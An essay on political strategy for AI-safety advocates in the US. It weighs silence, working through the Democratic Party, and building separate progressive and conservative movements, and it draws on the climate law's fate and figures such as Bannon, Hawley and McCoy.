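If AI safety advocates stay quiet, politicians can ignore their cause without losing votes. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that if advocates refuse to engage in "capital-P politics", their concerns "will be left out". The article argues that advocates have left a vacuum for industry lobbyists, populists and violent individuals to fill. In an earlier survey of 17 AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, insularity was one of the main complaints. Leicht himself admits that there is a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and says he has no solution.

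Working through one party would give AI-risk advocates a large organisation, committee chairs and candidates who need something to campaign on. In practice that party would be the Democrats. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, argue that few leaders have taken a strong stand on AI and that it is time they did. Their argument applies to both parties, but it helps to explain the appeal of choosing one, because voters can't demand action at an election if the candidates all say the same vague things.

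The climate movement's experience shows the risk of becoming partisan. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without a single Republican vote, and in 2025 Republicans repealed or cut short many of its tax credits. AI rules would be harder to pass that way, because the budget procedure Democrats used to avoid a filibuster covers taxes and spending but not safety standards. Trump could also veto them until January 2029. If AI safety became a Democratic cause, Hawley and other Republicans who support it would have more to lose by saying so.

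The remaining strategy is to build separate movements on the left and the right. The theory of party cues supports this, since people listen most to leaders on their own side. Bannon can reach Trump voters who would dismiss Sanders, and in May he signed a letter calling for something close to what many Democrats want. McCoy can talk to progressives about billionaires and surveillance without also trying to persuade conservatives in the same speech.

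If progressives and conservatives organise separately, their demands can diverge. Progressives may add labour rights and the environment, while conservatives add religious liberty or hostility to China, until no bill satisfies both. Each side may also have to defend working with people its supporters despise. The right-wing movement has a further problem because many of its leaders owe their influence to their closeness to Trump and lose some of it whenever they contradict him.

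Even so, separate movements look like the best of the three strategies while both parties remain divided. They can win Republican votes that a Democratic campaign would lose, and they put more pressure on politicians than private briefings do. But they need prominent conservatives who are willing to speak out. If candidates in the 2028 Republican primaries compete for Trump's supporters by repeating that the danger is a hoax, such conservatives will be harder to find.
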